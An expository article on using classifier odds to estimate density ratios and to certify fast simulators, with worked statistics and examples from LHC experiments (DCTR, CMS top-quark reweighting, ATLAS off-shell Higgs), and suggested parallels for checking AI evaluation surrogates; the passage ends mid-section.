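# Density-ratio classifiers as a test of fast simulators, from particle detectors to AI evaluation

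## How a classifier estimates a density ratio, and what certification would require

A density ratio is the probability of an outcome under one distribution divided by its probability under another. Particle physicists estimate such ratios with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell two kinds of thing apart. They train a classifier to distinguish collision events generated by a slow, accurate simulator from those generated by a fast, approximate one. If the classifier learns to separate the two samples, the simulators differ. Physicists can also convert its output into a weight for each fast event, so that the weighted fast sample resembles the slow one.

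People who test AI systems have a similar pair of sources. They can wait to see how a model behaves with real users, or they can run it on replayed conversations and simulated users and have an automatic grader score the results, which is cheaper and quicker. Here the first source is the reference, with distribution p, and the second is the surrogate, with distribution q. The physicists' classifier might show whether the surrogate gives the same results as the reference.

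### Full and fast simulation, and the matching pairs in AI evaluation

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, interpret their data by comparing recorded collisions with simulated ones. *G4HepEm* (Novák, Hahnfeld and Morgan, 2026) describes the chain of programs they use. The first generates the particles a collision produces. The second, the detector simulation, follows them through the detector and computes the energy they leave there. A third imitates the electronics, and then the same reconstruction software that handles real data works out which particles crossed the detector.

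Detector simulation is usually among the steps that take the most computing time. The standard program, Geant4, computes the path of every particle in small steps. In a calorimeter, the dense part of a detector that absorbs particles to measure their energy, a single energetic particle sets off a shower of secondary particles, which Geant4 also has to follow. Buss, Day-Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Jevons' Paradox and Fast Generative Simulation for HEP*, put the processor time for one photon at roughly 10 to 100 seconds, in events likely to contain about a thousand such particles.

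ATLAS, one of the two largest LHC experiments, used about 38% of its processor hours for detector simulation before the collider's third run, according to Novák and colleagues. That was more than it used for event generation, reconstruction and analysis together. For LHCb, a more specialised experiment at the same collider, *Computing and software for LHCb Upgrade II* (2025) puts the production of simulated samples at around 90% of offline computing. The upgraded, high-luminosity LHC should deliver roughly ten times the data of the first three runs combined, and experiments typically simulate two to three times as many events as they record. Novák and colleagues cut the time for full simulation of top-quark events by 14% to 21%, but they still conclude that full simulation alone can no longer supply enough events.

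Fast simulators replace parts of the full Geant4 simulation with stored showers, simplified formulas for the detector's response, or neural networks trained to imitate Geant4. The time saved depends on how much of the simulation they replace. *AtlFast3* (2021) describes a production system for whole ATLAS events that takes 20% of Geant4's processor time and in most cases agrees with it to within a few percent; ATLAS used it to simulate 7 billion events. The neural network that Buss and colleagues tested simulates only photon showers, but is about 100 times faster than Geant4 on an ordinary processor. Physicists still need full simulation because they tune the fast simulators against it, and because fast events may be unsuitable for measurements that depend on fine detector effects (Adelmann, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022, *New directions for surrogate models and differentiable programming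 for High Energy Physics*). So an experiment typically has too few accurate events, along with a large sample that is slightly inaccurate.

AI evaluation has at least three such pairs of surrogate and reference. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Those replies are the surrogate, and the newer model's actual traffic after release is the reference. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) supplies the other two pairs. It ran a customer-service benchmark with 451 real people in the role that a language model normally plays, which pairs simulated users with human ones. It also compared automatic ratings of the conversations with the ratings those people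 gave.

Both teams compare rates and scores on the two sides directly, so applying the physicists' weights to pairs like theirs is an inference from physics. The settings also differ in that a physicist can run more full simulation at any time, while real traffic from a new model exists only after the release decision that the surrogate should inform.

### From cross-entropy to the weight

Give every reference example the label 1 and every surrogate example the label 0. For an example x the classifier returns a number C(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the reference. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which charges −log C(x) for a reference example and −log(1 − C(x)) for a surrogate example. A confident wrong answer costs a lot and a confident right one almost nothing. With equally many examples from each side, and a great many of them,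 the total loss is proportional to

L = −Σ [ p(x) log C(x) + q(x) log(1 − C(x)) ],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x (for continuous outcomes it becomes an integral). A flexible enough classifier can pick C(x) separately for each outcome, so one can minimise the sum term by term. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives

p/C = q/(1 − C), and hence C = p/(p + q).

The second derivative of the loss, p/C² + q/(1 − C)², is positive, so this is a minimum. Dividing C by 1 − C cancels the common denominator:

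w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = C(x)/(1 − C(x)).

The odds that the best classifier assigns to "reference" are the density ratio. Andreassen and Nachman (2019) give a version of this derivation in *Neural Networks for Full Phase-space Reweighting and Parameter Tuning*, which introduced the reweighting method DCTR, and point out that squared-error loss leads to the same result. They explain that a classifier is useful because learning p and q separately is much harder than learning their ratio. In one calorimeter example from Adelmann and colleagues, each shower is an image of 27,000 cells. Nobody can fill a histogram with 27,000 dimensions, but a neural network can learn to sort such images into two classes.

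A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose each event falls into a low, middle or high energy bin, with the following shares.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference share p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Surrogate share q | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Best classifier output C | 0.455 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Weight w | 0.83 | 1 | 2 |
| Surrogate share after weighting | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The surrogate makes too few high-energy events and too many low-energy ones. Physicists correct for this by reweighting, which here means counting each high-energy event twice and each low-energy event as five sixths of an event.

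In practice the two samples rarely have the same size, since the reference is the expensive one. If the training set holds N_p reference examples and N_q surrogate examples, the best output becomes N_p p/(N_p p + N_q q), and its odds are too large by the factor N_p/N_q. The correction is to multiply by the inverse:

w(x) = (N_q/N_p) × C(x)/(1 − C(x)).

With 1,000 reference and 9,000 surrogate events, for instance, the high bin contains 200 reference events and 900 surrogate events. The classifier's output there is 0.18, so its odds are 0.22, and multiplying the odds by 9 recovers the weight of 2.

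This assumes that the surrogate can produce every outcome the reference can, or that its support covers the reference's. If q is zero in the high bin, there are no surrogate events there to count double.

### What weights cost, and when to trust them

Reweighting throws away precision. An average over a few heavily weighted events fluctuates more than an average over the same number of equal ones. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same statistical precision:

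n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw².

In the example, 1,000 surrogate events would include 600 low, 300 middle and 100 high. Their weights add up to 1,000 and their squared weights to about 1,117, so the effective sample size, n_eff, is about 896. The loss is only about 10% because the two distributions are close. If the surrogate instead put 69% of its events in the low bin, 30% in the middle and 1% in the high, each high event would need a weight of 20, and the effective size would drop to about 21% of the sample. Adelmann and colleagues call this effect statistical dilution. *Density Ratio Permutation Tests with connections to distributional shifts* (Bordino and Berrett, 2025) avoids importance sampling, the related practice of redrawing a sample according to its weights, because the smaller effective sample makes its tests less powerful.

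The formula for w also uses the classifier's output as a probability, which is justified only if the classifier is calibrated. For example, two thirds of the examples to which it assigns 0.667 should come from the reference. A classifier can separate the two samples well without being calibrated. An overconfident classifier that squares the correct odds would output 0.41, 0.50 and 0.80 for the three bins. It would rank the bins in the right order and classify as well as the best classifier. But its weights would be 0.69, 1 and 4, which after normalisation put 36% of the weighted sample in the high bin. The reference has 20% there and the unweighted surrogate has 10%, so the weighting would increase the error from ten percentage points to sixteen.

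Das, Favaro and colleagues (2023), in *How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks*, recommend two checks. One is a calibration curve, which plots predicted probabilities against observed frequencies. The other is to apply the weights and see whether the surrogate moves closer to the reference, which physicists call a closure test when they run it on data or quantities not used in training. For collision events with few particles, they expect a classifier to get the ratio right to about 0.1%, while the generators under test are off by 1% to 10%. If so, the classifier's error is much smaller than the errors it is used to measure. But this expectation is for fairly simple physics data and does not carry over to long conversations. Bordino and Berrett offer a more formal check, a permutation test of whether a proposed ratio is correct, but error in a ratio estimated from data raises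 the test's false-alarm rate.

### Bounds that connect a classifier to a guarantee

Total variation distance (TV) relates how well a classifier can separate p from q to how wrong an evaluation can be. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same event, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. In the example, TV is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1.

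For any score f between 0 and 1, the averages under the reference and the surrogate differ by at most TV. The difference is Σ f(x)(p(x) − q(x)), which is largest when f is 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 elsewhere, and then it equals TV. Pass rates, misbehaviour rates and rescaled ratings are all averages of such scores, so a known TV of 0.1 would cap the error in each at ten percentage points.

The cap limits the absolute difference between two rates, so it is weak for rare events. In the example, the shares of high-energy events differ by exactly 0.1, which is also a factor of two. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 surrogate conversations and once in 1,000 real ones, the rates differ by a factor of ten but by only 0.0009 in absolute terms, which a TV of 0.001 allows.

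TV also determines the best possible accuracy. By Le Cam's lemma, the two error rates of any detector add up to at least 1 − TV. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this lemma to spotting machine-written text. A detector that labels each example by whichever of p and q is larger reaches that minimum. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, can therefore be at most (1 + TV)/2. In the example, this maximum is 0.55. Calling high-energy events "reference" and all others "surrogate" achieves it, with 20% of reference events and 90% of surrogate events labeled correctly. Medical statisticians know TV as the Youden index, a standard summary of how well a diagnostic test performs. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) gives this index as half the summed absolute difference between the two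 densities.

Papers more often report the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random reference example above a random surrogate one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no separation. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the fraction of reference examples the classifier flags against the fraction of surrogate examples it flags by mistake, as the threshold moves. In the three-bin example, the best classifier's curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.5) to (1, 1), with an area of 0.565 under it.

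By Le Cam's lemma, the ROC curve rises at most TV above the diagonal, so the area under it is at most 0.5 + TV − TV²/2, or 0.595 in the example. The best classifier's curve is concave and reaches this limit at one or more points. The area under it is therefore at least the area under two straight lines joining any such point to the ends of the curve, which is 0.5 + TV/2, or 0.55 in the example.

The best AUC reaches the ceiling when p and q give the same probability to every outcome that is possible under both, and it equals the floor when the ratio takes just two values. Chakraborty and colleagues write that a detector using the true ratio attains the ceiling for any two distributions, but the three bins are a counterexample, with a best AUC of 0.565.

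Das and colleagues encountered the floor in practice when they removed simulated jets (sprays of particles from a collision) above a certain mass, so that the surrogate lacked the tail. The AUC stayed close to 0.5, as the bounds imply. If the surrogate lacks a fraction ε of the reference and is otherwise right, the best possible AUC is 0.5 + ε/2, so losing 1% of all jets raises it only to 0.505. A physicist looking for a new heavy particle may care only about that 1%. The missing jets did show up in the weights, as a long tail of large values in the reference sample.

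### Why the test works in one direction only

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the standard procedure. The tester labels each example by the sample it came from, pools and shuffles the examples, and splits them into a training set and a test set. The tester then trains a classifier on the training set and measures its accuracy on the test set. If p and q are identical, each test prediction has a one-half chance of being correct, so the accuracy has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n) for n test examples. An accuracy too high to be explained by chance is evidence that the distributions differ. With 1,000 test examples, the threshold at the usual 5% level is about 52.6%.

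One of their experiments tried to distinguish machine-learning papers by topic. With 216 test examples, their neural-network version detected the difference between Bayesian and deep-learning papers in every run. When both samples came from the Bayesian papers, it raised a false alarm in 0.2% of runs. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, note that any analyst who checks a classifier against random guessing is running a two-sample test, knowingly or not.

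If a classifier beats chance on fresh examples, the two distributions differ, however crude or badly trained the classifier is. The difference may be trivial, such as a different number of decimal places in the two files.

A classifier may fail to distinguish the surrogate from the reference even when their distributions differ, for several reasons. One is that its input features may hide the difference. Suppose the classifier in the three-bin example is given only whether an event belongs to the middle bin. The low and high bins then merge into one, which holds 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 of the reference and 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 of the surrogate. The classifier's accuracy will be exactly 50% with any amount of data, even though the surrogate makes half as many high-energy events as it should.

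Training is another weak point. Das and colleagues expected the output to vary from one training to the next on such similar samples, so they averaged 25 saved classifiers from five trainings to get a stable answer. A team learns little from a single training that gives 50%.

The test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference, also depends on the amount of test data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for it. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 55%, the best available in the example, and a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula gives a power of about 26% with 100 test transcripts and about 94% with 1,000. Flexible classifiers find subtler patterns but need more training examples, which leaves fewer for the test when the total number of transcripts is fixed.

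The AUC bounds quantify this asymmetry. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.565, ignoring sampling error. The best possible AUC is at least that high, so the ceiling formula implies a TV of at least 0.067. A user of the surrogate wants an upper limit on TV. The floor formula gives 0.13, but using it requires knowing that no better classifier exists, and nobody knows that for real showers or transcripts.

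More careful statistics on the test set do not close this gap. *Beyond Realism* (2026) puts a confidence bound on the balanced accuracy of a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real from generated data. With N held-out examples, the observed accuracy lies within √(log(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points. The bound is valid, but it applies only to the particular discriminator that was trained.

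### Equivalence tests reverse the burden of proof

An ordinary two-sample test assumes that p and q are equal and looks for evidence against that. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give two reasons why this is unsuited to establishing equivalence. Failing to reject equality may only reflect a lack of power. And with enough data the test will reject any surrogate, because no model is exactly right. By the power formula above, a test using a classifier with 50.1% true accuracy will reject an excellent surrogate 95% of the time with 2.7 million test examples. *Certifying quantum generative models beyond the Fisher trace* (2026) rejects permutation tests on the same grounds, because a generator's difference from its target can be statistically significant at any level and still be well within the tolerance.

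An equivalence test reverses the usual hypotheses, so its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as some tolerance. The surrogate passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that null, so a small or noisy sample makes passing harder. The simplest version is the "two one-sided tests" procedure, or TOST, which shows that a difference Δ lies between −τ and τ by rejecting Δ ≥ τ with one test and Δ ≤ −τ with another. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely within the tolerance.

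Here are both kinds of test applied to the share of high-energy events in the example. The tolerance of 0.15 is deliberately generous, and the observed shares happen to equal the true ones.

| Events per sample | Test of "no difference" | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent within 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | does not reject (p-value about 0.16) | −0.02 to 0.22 | not shown |
| 1,000 | rejects (p-value below 0.001) | 0.07 to 0.13 | yes |

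The two tests disagree in both rows. Someone who reads "no significant difference" as a pass would accept the surrogate on almost no evidence with 50 events per side, and reject it with 1,000 even though it is good enough for this purpose. If the purpose instead required a tolerance of 0.05, the surrogate would demonstrably fail, because the interval in the second row lies entirely outside that tolerance.

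Engineers already accept simulators this way. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), an AI agent builds a model of a factory, which is compared with a reference model over 100 runs of each. The agent's model counts as valid only if the 90% interval for its relative difference from the reference stays within 5% for throughput and utilisation and within 15% for contents and waiting times. The criterion is set so that a correct model passes at least 95% of the time.

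Certification requires both a tolerance and the right null hypothesis. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) tests whether a classifier's stated probabilities match the true ones, and its null hypothesis is that the mismatch is below a tolerance. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence of bad calibration, but failing to reject it doesn't show that calibration is good. Anyone who wants to trust a set of weights still needs the opposite test, in which the null hypothesis is that the mismatch exceeds the tolerance.

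The difference Δ can be a single number, such as a difference in means, or a distance between whole distributions. Liu and Gandy use kernel discrepancies for the latter. To compare two samples, they use the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest gap between a function's average under p and its average under q, over a restricted family of functions. One version of their test relies on a normal approximation and can exceed its stated error rate when the tolerance is small. The other uses resampling, which keeps the error rate but detects equivalence less often. They also propose choosing the tolerance from the data, as the smallest one at which the test has a given power. This makes sense for planning a study, but it seems backwards for a certificate, because the tolerance then depends on how much data there was rather than on how much error the user can accept.

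Certifying a small TV would cover every score at once, but this is not feasible with rich data. Suppose a surrogate draws at random from a stored library of a billion reference showers. If energies are continuous, the chance that a fresh shower exactly matches a stored one is zero, so the TV between library and reference is 1, the maximum. Yet 10,000 draws will most likely contain no repeats and will look just like fresh showers. The surrogate's average will also be almost exactly right for any score chosen before the library was filled. A small TV is therefore sufficient for a good evaluation but not necessary, and for named quantities it is easier to compare the averages directly.

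### What a certificate has to name

Certifying a surrogate means showing, at a stated confidence level, that it differs from the reference by less than a stated tolerance on a stated quantity. The issuer has to commit to five things.

1. The quantity. Buss and colleagues argue that a fast simulator should face judgement after reconstruction, on the quantities an analysis uses. A model can match a few cell-level distributions and still contain artefacts that upset the reconstruction, while a model that matched every cell perfectly would probably run slower than Geant4. Their own benchmark compares the energy and mass of reconstructed pions.

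2. The tolerance, in the units of that quantity and fixed in advance. Buss and colleagues treat two simulators as interchangeable once they agree "within uncertainties" after reconstruction. Error bars widen as samples shrink, so by itself this is an ordinary test of no difference, and the worst data pass it most easily. For rare behaviours the tolerance should be a ratio, because an absolute margin of one percentage point would let a tenfold error through.

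3. The features. If a classifier supplies the evidence or the weights, the claim covers only what the classifier could see, as the merged bins showed.

4. The input distribution. An evaluation has inputs (prompts, tasks, incoming particles) and outcomes given those inputs, and the density ratio is the product of a ratio for each. When only the mix of inputs changes, statisticians speak of covariate shift, and Bordino and Berrett note that the whole ratio then depends on the inputs alone. A surrogate can also respond wrongly to the right inputs. Williams and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately, and the two can partly cancel, so a match on one set of inputs need not survive a change of inputs. Where the inputs fall into distinct scenarios, *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) bounds the quantiles of the gap across scenarios, which makes it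 possible to say how bad the worst tenth is.

5. The sample size on each side, with the confidence level. For a weighted surrogate the raw count flatters the evidence, and the effective sample size is the fairer figure.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *AuditLock*, have built a procedure of this kind for synthetic versions of confidential data, such as census files. Before anyone opens the protected audit sample, the data's custodian fixes the intended use, the candidate files, the analyses and a tolerance τ for each. The audit then runs each analysis twice, once with a model trained on synthetic data and once with a model trained on real data, and compares their losses on the same n audit records. A candidate passes if the observed gap plus a margin h is no larger than τ. For a single comparison, with paired differences between −B and B and an error probability α, the margin is

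h = B √(2 log(2/α)/n).

They also require a negative control, a deliberately bad candidate that must fail. If it passes, the audit was too lax to mean anything.

By the same reasoning, an audit of (8B²/η²) log(2/α) records is sure to be enough if the true gap lies inside the tolerance by an amount η. For a perfect surrogate with B = 1, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 11,800 records. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number to about 47,200, while checking 20 analyses at once at the original tolerance raises it only to about 21,400.

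A candidate that does not pass gets a "hold". Opoku and Banahene caution that a hold is not evidence of a gap beyond the tolerance, since the audit may have been too small. If developers adjust their generator after seeing the audit results, the bound no longer applies to a next round that reuses the same records.

In their trials, learned generators trained on 4,000 rows at default settings were certified in one of 18 fits in the first round and on none of 12 tables in the second. A Gaussian copula, a much simpler statistical model, passed every time, but its margin was smaller than the step to which the procedure rounds its tolerances.

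## Reweighting one simulation into another at the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists reweighted simulated events long before they had neural networks. The traditional method uses two histograms of the same quantity, one from the sample they have and one from the sample they want. For each bin, they divide the wanted sample's share of events by the available sample's share, then assign the result as a weight to every available event in that bin. The weights in the three-bin energy example are calculated this way. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a thesis on ATLAS data, calls this a simple form of density-ratio estimation and notes that it does not extend beyond a few dimensions.

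### Histogram ratios and boosted trees

The obstacle is the number of bins, since ten bins in each of 11 variables make 100 billion cells. CMS, the other of the LHC's two largest experiments, expects to need about 160 billion simulated events a year once the upgraded collider is running, according to *Reweighting simulated events using machine-learning techniques in the CMS experiment* (2024). That would still average fewer than two events per cell. So physicists correct one or two variables and hope that this also corrects the others.

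Reweighting a simulation to match data in some variables can worsen the match in others. Rogozhnikov (2016), in *Reweighting with Boosted Decision Trees*, compared 11 variables describing B mesons and muons, with real data as the reference and simulation as the surrogate. He measured the mismatch in each variable by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match. Reweighting in bins of two variables cut their distances from 0.248 to 0.010 and from 0.096 to 0.004, but the distance grew in seven of the other nine variables. For the B meson's sideways momentum, it rose from 0.059 to 0.068.

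Reweighting by classifier odds needs no bins, and in Rogozhnikov's test it did much better overall. But it worsened two variables that had been nearly right beforehand. The distance for the meson's lifetime rose from 0.004 to 0.032. He points out that the method is inaccurate where the density ratio is high, and suggests this is because nearly all events there belong to one class, so they are easy to classify and contribute little to the training loss. Training therefore mostly improves the classifier elsewhere, although the weights matter most in these regions.

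His alternative builds the weights in rounds, using many small decision trees. A decision tree splits the events into a few regions with yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the momentum exceeds some value. Each round has three steps.

1. Grow a shallow tree whose regions show the largest mismatch, as measured by the sum over regions of (w_sim − w_real)²/(w_sim + w_real), where w_sim and w_real are the total weights of simulated and real events in the region.
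2. In each region, compute the ratio of real to simulated weight.
3. Multiply the weights of the simulated events there by that ratio, and grow the next tree on the mismatch that remains.

The algorithm still divides one histogram by another, but it puts the bins where the samples disagree. After reweighting, no variable had a distance above 0.0075. Only the lifetime got worse, rising slightly from 0.0037 to 0.0044.

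Two samples can agree on all 11 histograms and still have different joint distributions. Suppose two quantities are each high half the time in both samples, but they are always high or low together in the reference and vary independently in the surrogate. The histograms agree, yet half of the surrogate's events pair a high value with a low one, which never happens in the reference. Rogozhnikov therefore ran a classifier two-sample test on the real and the weighted simulated events. The classifier still separated them easily after the binned reweighting, but much less well after either of the machine-learning methods. He considers this test more relevant than comparing histograms, because the next step in such an analysis is usually a classifier, and the test shows whether a classifier can exploit the remaining difference.

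### DCTR: one network for a whole range of settings

Andreassen and Nachman extended the classifier method from a list of chosen variables to all the particles in a jet. The main use of their method, DCTR ("deep neural networks using classification for tuning and reweighting"), is to vary the settings of an event generator. Generators such as Pythia have many adjustable parameters whose values theory does not fix. Physicists want to know how other values would change their results, and the direct way to find out is to generate a new sample for each value and rerun the whole detector simulation.

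Reweighting makes the second run unnecessary. Let z be the particles that come out of a collision and x the detector's response to them. The detector responds to the particles in the same way whatever generator setting produced them, so a single function r(x|z) describes it in both samples. If w(z) = p(z)/q(z) is the ratio at the particle level, then

∫ r(x|z) q(z) w(z) dz = ∫ r(x|z) p(z) dz.

The left side is the existing detector-level sample with particle-level weights, and the right side is what a full simulation at the new setting would have produced. The surrogate takes no less computation per event than the reference, but its detector simulation has already been run.

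A jet has no fixed number of particles and no natural order among them, which makes it awkward as input for an ordinary network. Andreassen and Nachman used a "particle flow network", which has two parts:

f = F( Φ(p₁) + Φ(p₂) + … + Φ(pₙ) ).

The first part, Φ, turns the momentum, direction and type of one particle into 128 numbers. Adding these up over all particles gives 128 numbers for the jet, regardless of how many particles it has or their order. The second part, F, turns the sum into the classifier's output. Both parts are small, with 100 nodes per hidden layer, and each training run took 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics card.

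The network takes the generator parameter θ as an extra input. One training class holds jets generated at Pythia's default setting, and the other holds jets generated at values of θ spread evenly over a range. Each jet in the second class is paired with the value used to generate it. The default jets are assigned values from the same range, because the network could separate the classes by θ alone if they all carried their true value. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that the parameter must have the same distribution in both classes. After training, the odds are a function w(x, θ) that can be evaluated at any setting within the range.

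The test data were jets from simulated electron-positron collisions, with one million events for each set of Pythia parameters. Andreassen and Nachman varied three parameters. The first is the strength of the strong force in the particle shower, which affects almost everything about a jet. The second, aLund, affects how momentum is shared when quarks turn into observable particles, and changes most distributions by only about a percent. The third sets how often strange quarks appear, and affects only particles that contain them, such as kaons.

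For the strong coupling, they started from many different values and compared the number of particles per jet in the weighted and target samples. They measured the mismatch with χ²/ndf, which divides the squared differences between two histograms by the size expected from chance. After reweighting, its average over ten trainings was consistent with 1, so the remaining differences looked like random noise. Two more complicated measures of a jet's internal structure also agreed. For the strangeness parameter, the network changed only the distributions of strange particles.

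A χ²/ndf near 1 means only that the test detected no difference. In a sample of a million jets, a bin that holds 1% of them has a random error of about 1%, so the test would not detect a smaller error in the weights there.

The same trained network can also estimate unknown settings. Given a sample from an unknown θ, one computes the classifier's loss for separating it from the default sample at each candidate θ and picks the θ with the lowest loss. This works because w(x, θ) comes from the best classifier for that θ, and any other classifier has a higher loss on average. The results below are means and standard deviations over runs from different random starting points, ten for the single fits and 20 for the joint ones. In the blinded fit, the true values were hidden until the fit was over.

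| Parameter | One at a time: target, fit | Three together: target, fit | Three together, blinded: target, fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coupling | 0.1600, 0.1601 ± 0.0018 | 0.1200, 0.1195 ± 0.0022 | 0.1700, 0.1707 ± 0.0022 |
| aLund | 0.8000, 0.7980 ± 0.0257 | 0.6000, 0.6276 ± 0.0373 | 0.7500, 0.7425 ± 0.0453 |
| Strangeness | 0.2750, 0.2754 ± 0.0065 | 0.1200, 0.1203 ± 0.0071 | 0.1400, 0.1422 ± 0.0065 |

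Every fit lies within one standard deviation of its target. This test is slightly lenient, because each fit is the mean of 20 runs, which should vary about 4.5 times less than a single run. The joint fit for aLund, 0.628, is about three standard errors above its target of 0.600. This could be a small bias or a chance feature of the event samples that all 20 runs shared.

Fitting this way requires the weights and the data to be at the same level, either both before the detector simulation or both after it. Real data exist only after the detector, so Andreassen and Nachman propose a variant with two classifiers. The first supplies particle-level weights for each θ. The second is trained to distinguish the data from the weighted simulation at the detector level, and the best θ is the one for which it separates them least well.

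Reweighting assumes that the two simulations have the same support, which Andreassen and Nachman consider true in most physical applications. Where the ratio is far from 1, they suggest adding a term to the training that limits large weights, though their own examples did not need it. Such a term protects the effective sample size by deliberately making the largest weights inaccurate.

### Simulated top quarks at CMS

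CMS had a practical reason to adopt DCTR. Detector simulation and reconstruction take more than 75% of the processor time for its simulated samples. The samples with varied settings have fewer than half as many events as the main one, and in one measurement of the top quark's mass, their small size was the largest source of uncertainty. An early trial in *Machine learning approaches for parameter reweighting in Monte-Carlo samples* (Guglielmi, 2022) used two million events for each of four settings and brought one simulated top-quark sample to within 5% of another. The full CMS study covers three cases, all with pairs of top quarks.

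The first concerns h_damp, a parameter that controls how much energetic radiation the generator produces along with the top quarks. CMS trained one network for an upward variation and one for a downward variation, with 40 million events per setting. The networks' only inputs were the momenta and types of the two top quarks. Before reweighting, the varied samples differed from the main one by up to 10% in the sideways momentum of the top-quark pair. On 100 million independent test events, the weighted and target samples agreed to within 1% in the pair's direction and to within 2% in its momentum. After the generator had turned the quarks into observable particles, the samples also agreed to within 1% in the number of jets and the jets' total momentum.

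The weights were close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and all were between 0.8 and 1.2. Reweighting therefore reduced the statistical precision by only about 1%, according to the effective-sample-size formula. CMS also repeated the training 50 times on random subsets of the events, and the results varied by less than 0.5% at low momentum and about 2% at the highest momentum.

CMS compares the 2% deviation to the statistical error in a sample of 250 million events, which is about as large. The main samples can contain several billion events, so the accuracy of the weights now limits the result at high momentum, and adding more events would not improve it.

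The second case is the way b quarks turn into observable particles, which depends on a parameter r_b. CMS trained a single network for the whole range from 0.6 to 1.4, using 2.5 million events at the default value and 250,000 at each of ten other values. Before reweighting, the distribution of the b particle's share of the energy differed from the target by a χ²/ndf of up to 650. Afterwards, the χ²/ndf was about 1 at all ten values. Because the network was trained on these same values, the test did not check interpolation between them, which is the main advantage of a continuous parameter.

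In the third case, the two samples come from different generators. Theorists compute collisions through a series of increasingly accurate approximations. CMS reweighted a next-to-leading order (NLO) simulation to match a slower, more accurate next-to-next-to-leading order (NNLO) one. CMS used ten million events of each kind for training and about as many for testing. The two simulations differed by up to 15% in the top quark's momentum. After reweighting, they agreed within statistical errors in that variable and in every other property of the top-quark pair that CMS examined.

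For comparison, CMS also tried the traditional method with bins in two variables, the momentum and direction of the pair. This method matched the pair's momentum to about 2%, but it was off by up to 6% in the momentum of the single top quark, which was not one of the two variables.

The agreement extended to quantities that were not inputs to the network, such as the angle between the two top quarks. This is not a strong additional test, because the angle follows directly from the two quarks' directions, which were inputs. The reweighted sample did not accurately match the NNLO simulation in the number of jets, which depends on additional radiation that the network had no information about. The weights are therefore right for the top quarks and quantities computed from them, but an analysis that counts jets cannot rely on them.

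The NNLO sample was also harder to train on because about 10% of its events have negative weights, compared with about 1% at NLO. These generators use negative weights to make infinities cancel. With cross-entropy, a negative-weight event that the classifier gets confidently wrong lowers the loss without limit, so training can become unstable. CMS switched to squared error, which leads to the same ratio but is bounded, and trained on batches of 131,072 events so that the negative weights averaged out. *Loop-induced gg→ZH at NLO+PS for LHC simulations* (2026) handles negative weights more crudely in a similar task. It trains 20 boosted-tree classifiers on 17 variables to reweight a leading-order simulation to NLO, and sets negative weights to zero during training. The classifiers then learn the ratio to a slightly wrong target, so the closure test against the real NLO sample is needed to show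 whether the reweighting works. A final factor forces agreement in the combined mass of the two outgoing particles, so agreement in that variable is little evidence that the classifiers are accurate.

The method saves up to 75% of the processor time that a varied sample would normally take. CMS still has to generate the varied events for training, but it does not have to simulate the detector for them, and it can delete them afterwards. CMS uses the method, and has also applied classifier weights to make simulated calorimeter showers resemble real ones, in *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features in the CMS calorimeter with machine-learning techniques* (2026).

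### Off-shell Higgs bosons at ATLAS: the ratio as the measurement

An error of 1% or 2% in the CMS weights slightly distorts an estimate of uncertainty. ATLAS has used classifier ratios where errors matter more. It published the method in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2025) and the result in *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H*→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2025).

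A Higgs boson normally has a mass close to 125 GeV, but one that appears briefly as an intermediate step in a collision can have a much higher mass. Physicists call such a boson off-shell. The Higgs boson's total width, a measure of how quickly it decays, is predicted to be 4.1 MeV. This is hundreds of times smaller than the detector's mass resolution, so physicists can't measure the width directly. Instead, they infer it from how often off-shell bosons are produced compared with normal ones.

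ATLAS looked for off-shell bosons that decay into four electrons or muons. Other processes produce the same four particles, and by the rules of quantum mechanics they interfere with the signal. Let μ be the strength of the signal relative to the prediction. For the main production process, the distribution of events is then

p(x|μ) ∝ (μ − √μ) ν_S p_S(x) + √μ ν_SBI p_SBI(x) + (1 − √μ) ν_B p_B(x).

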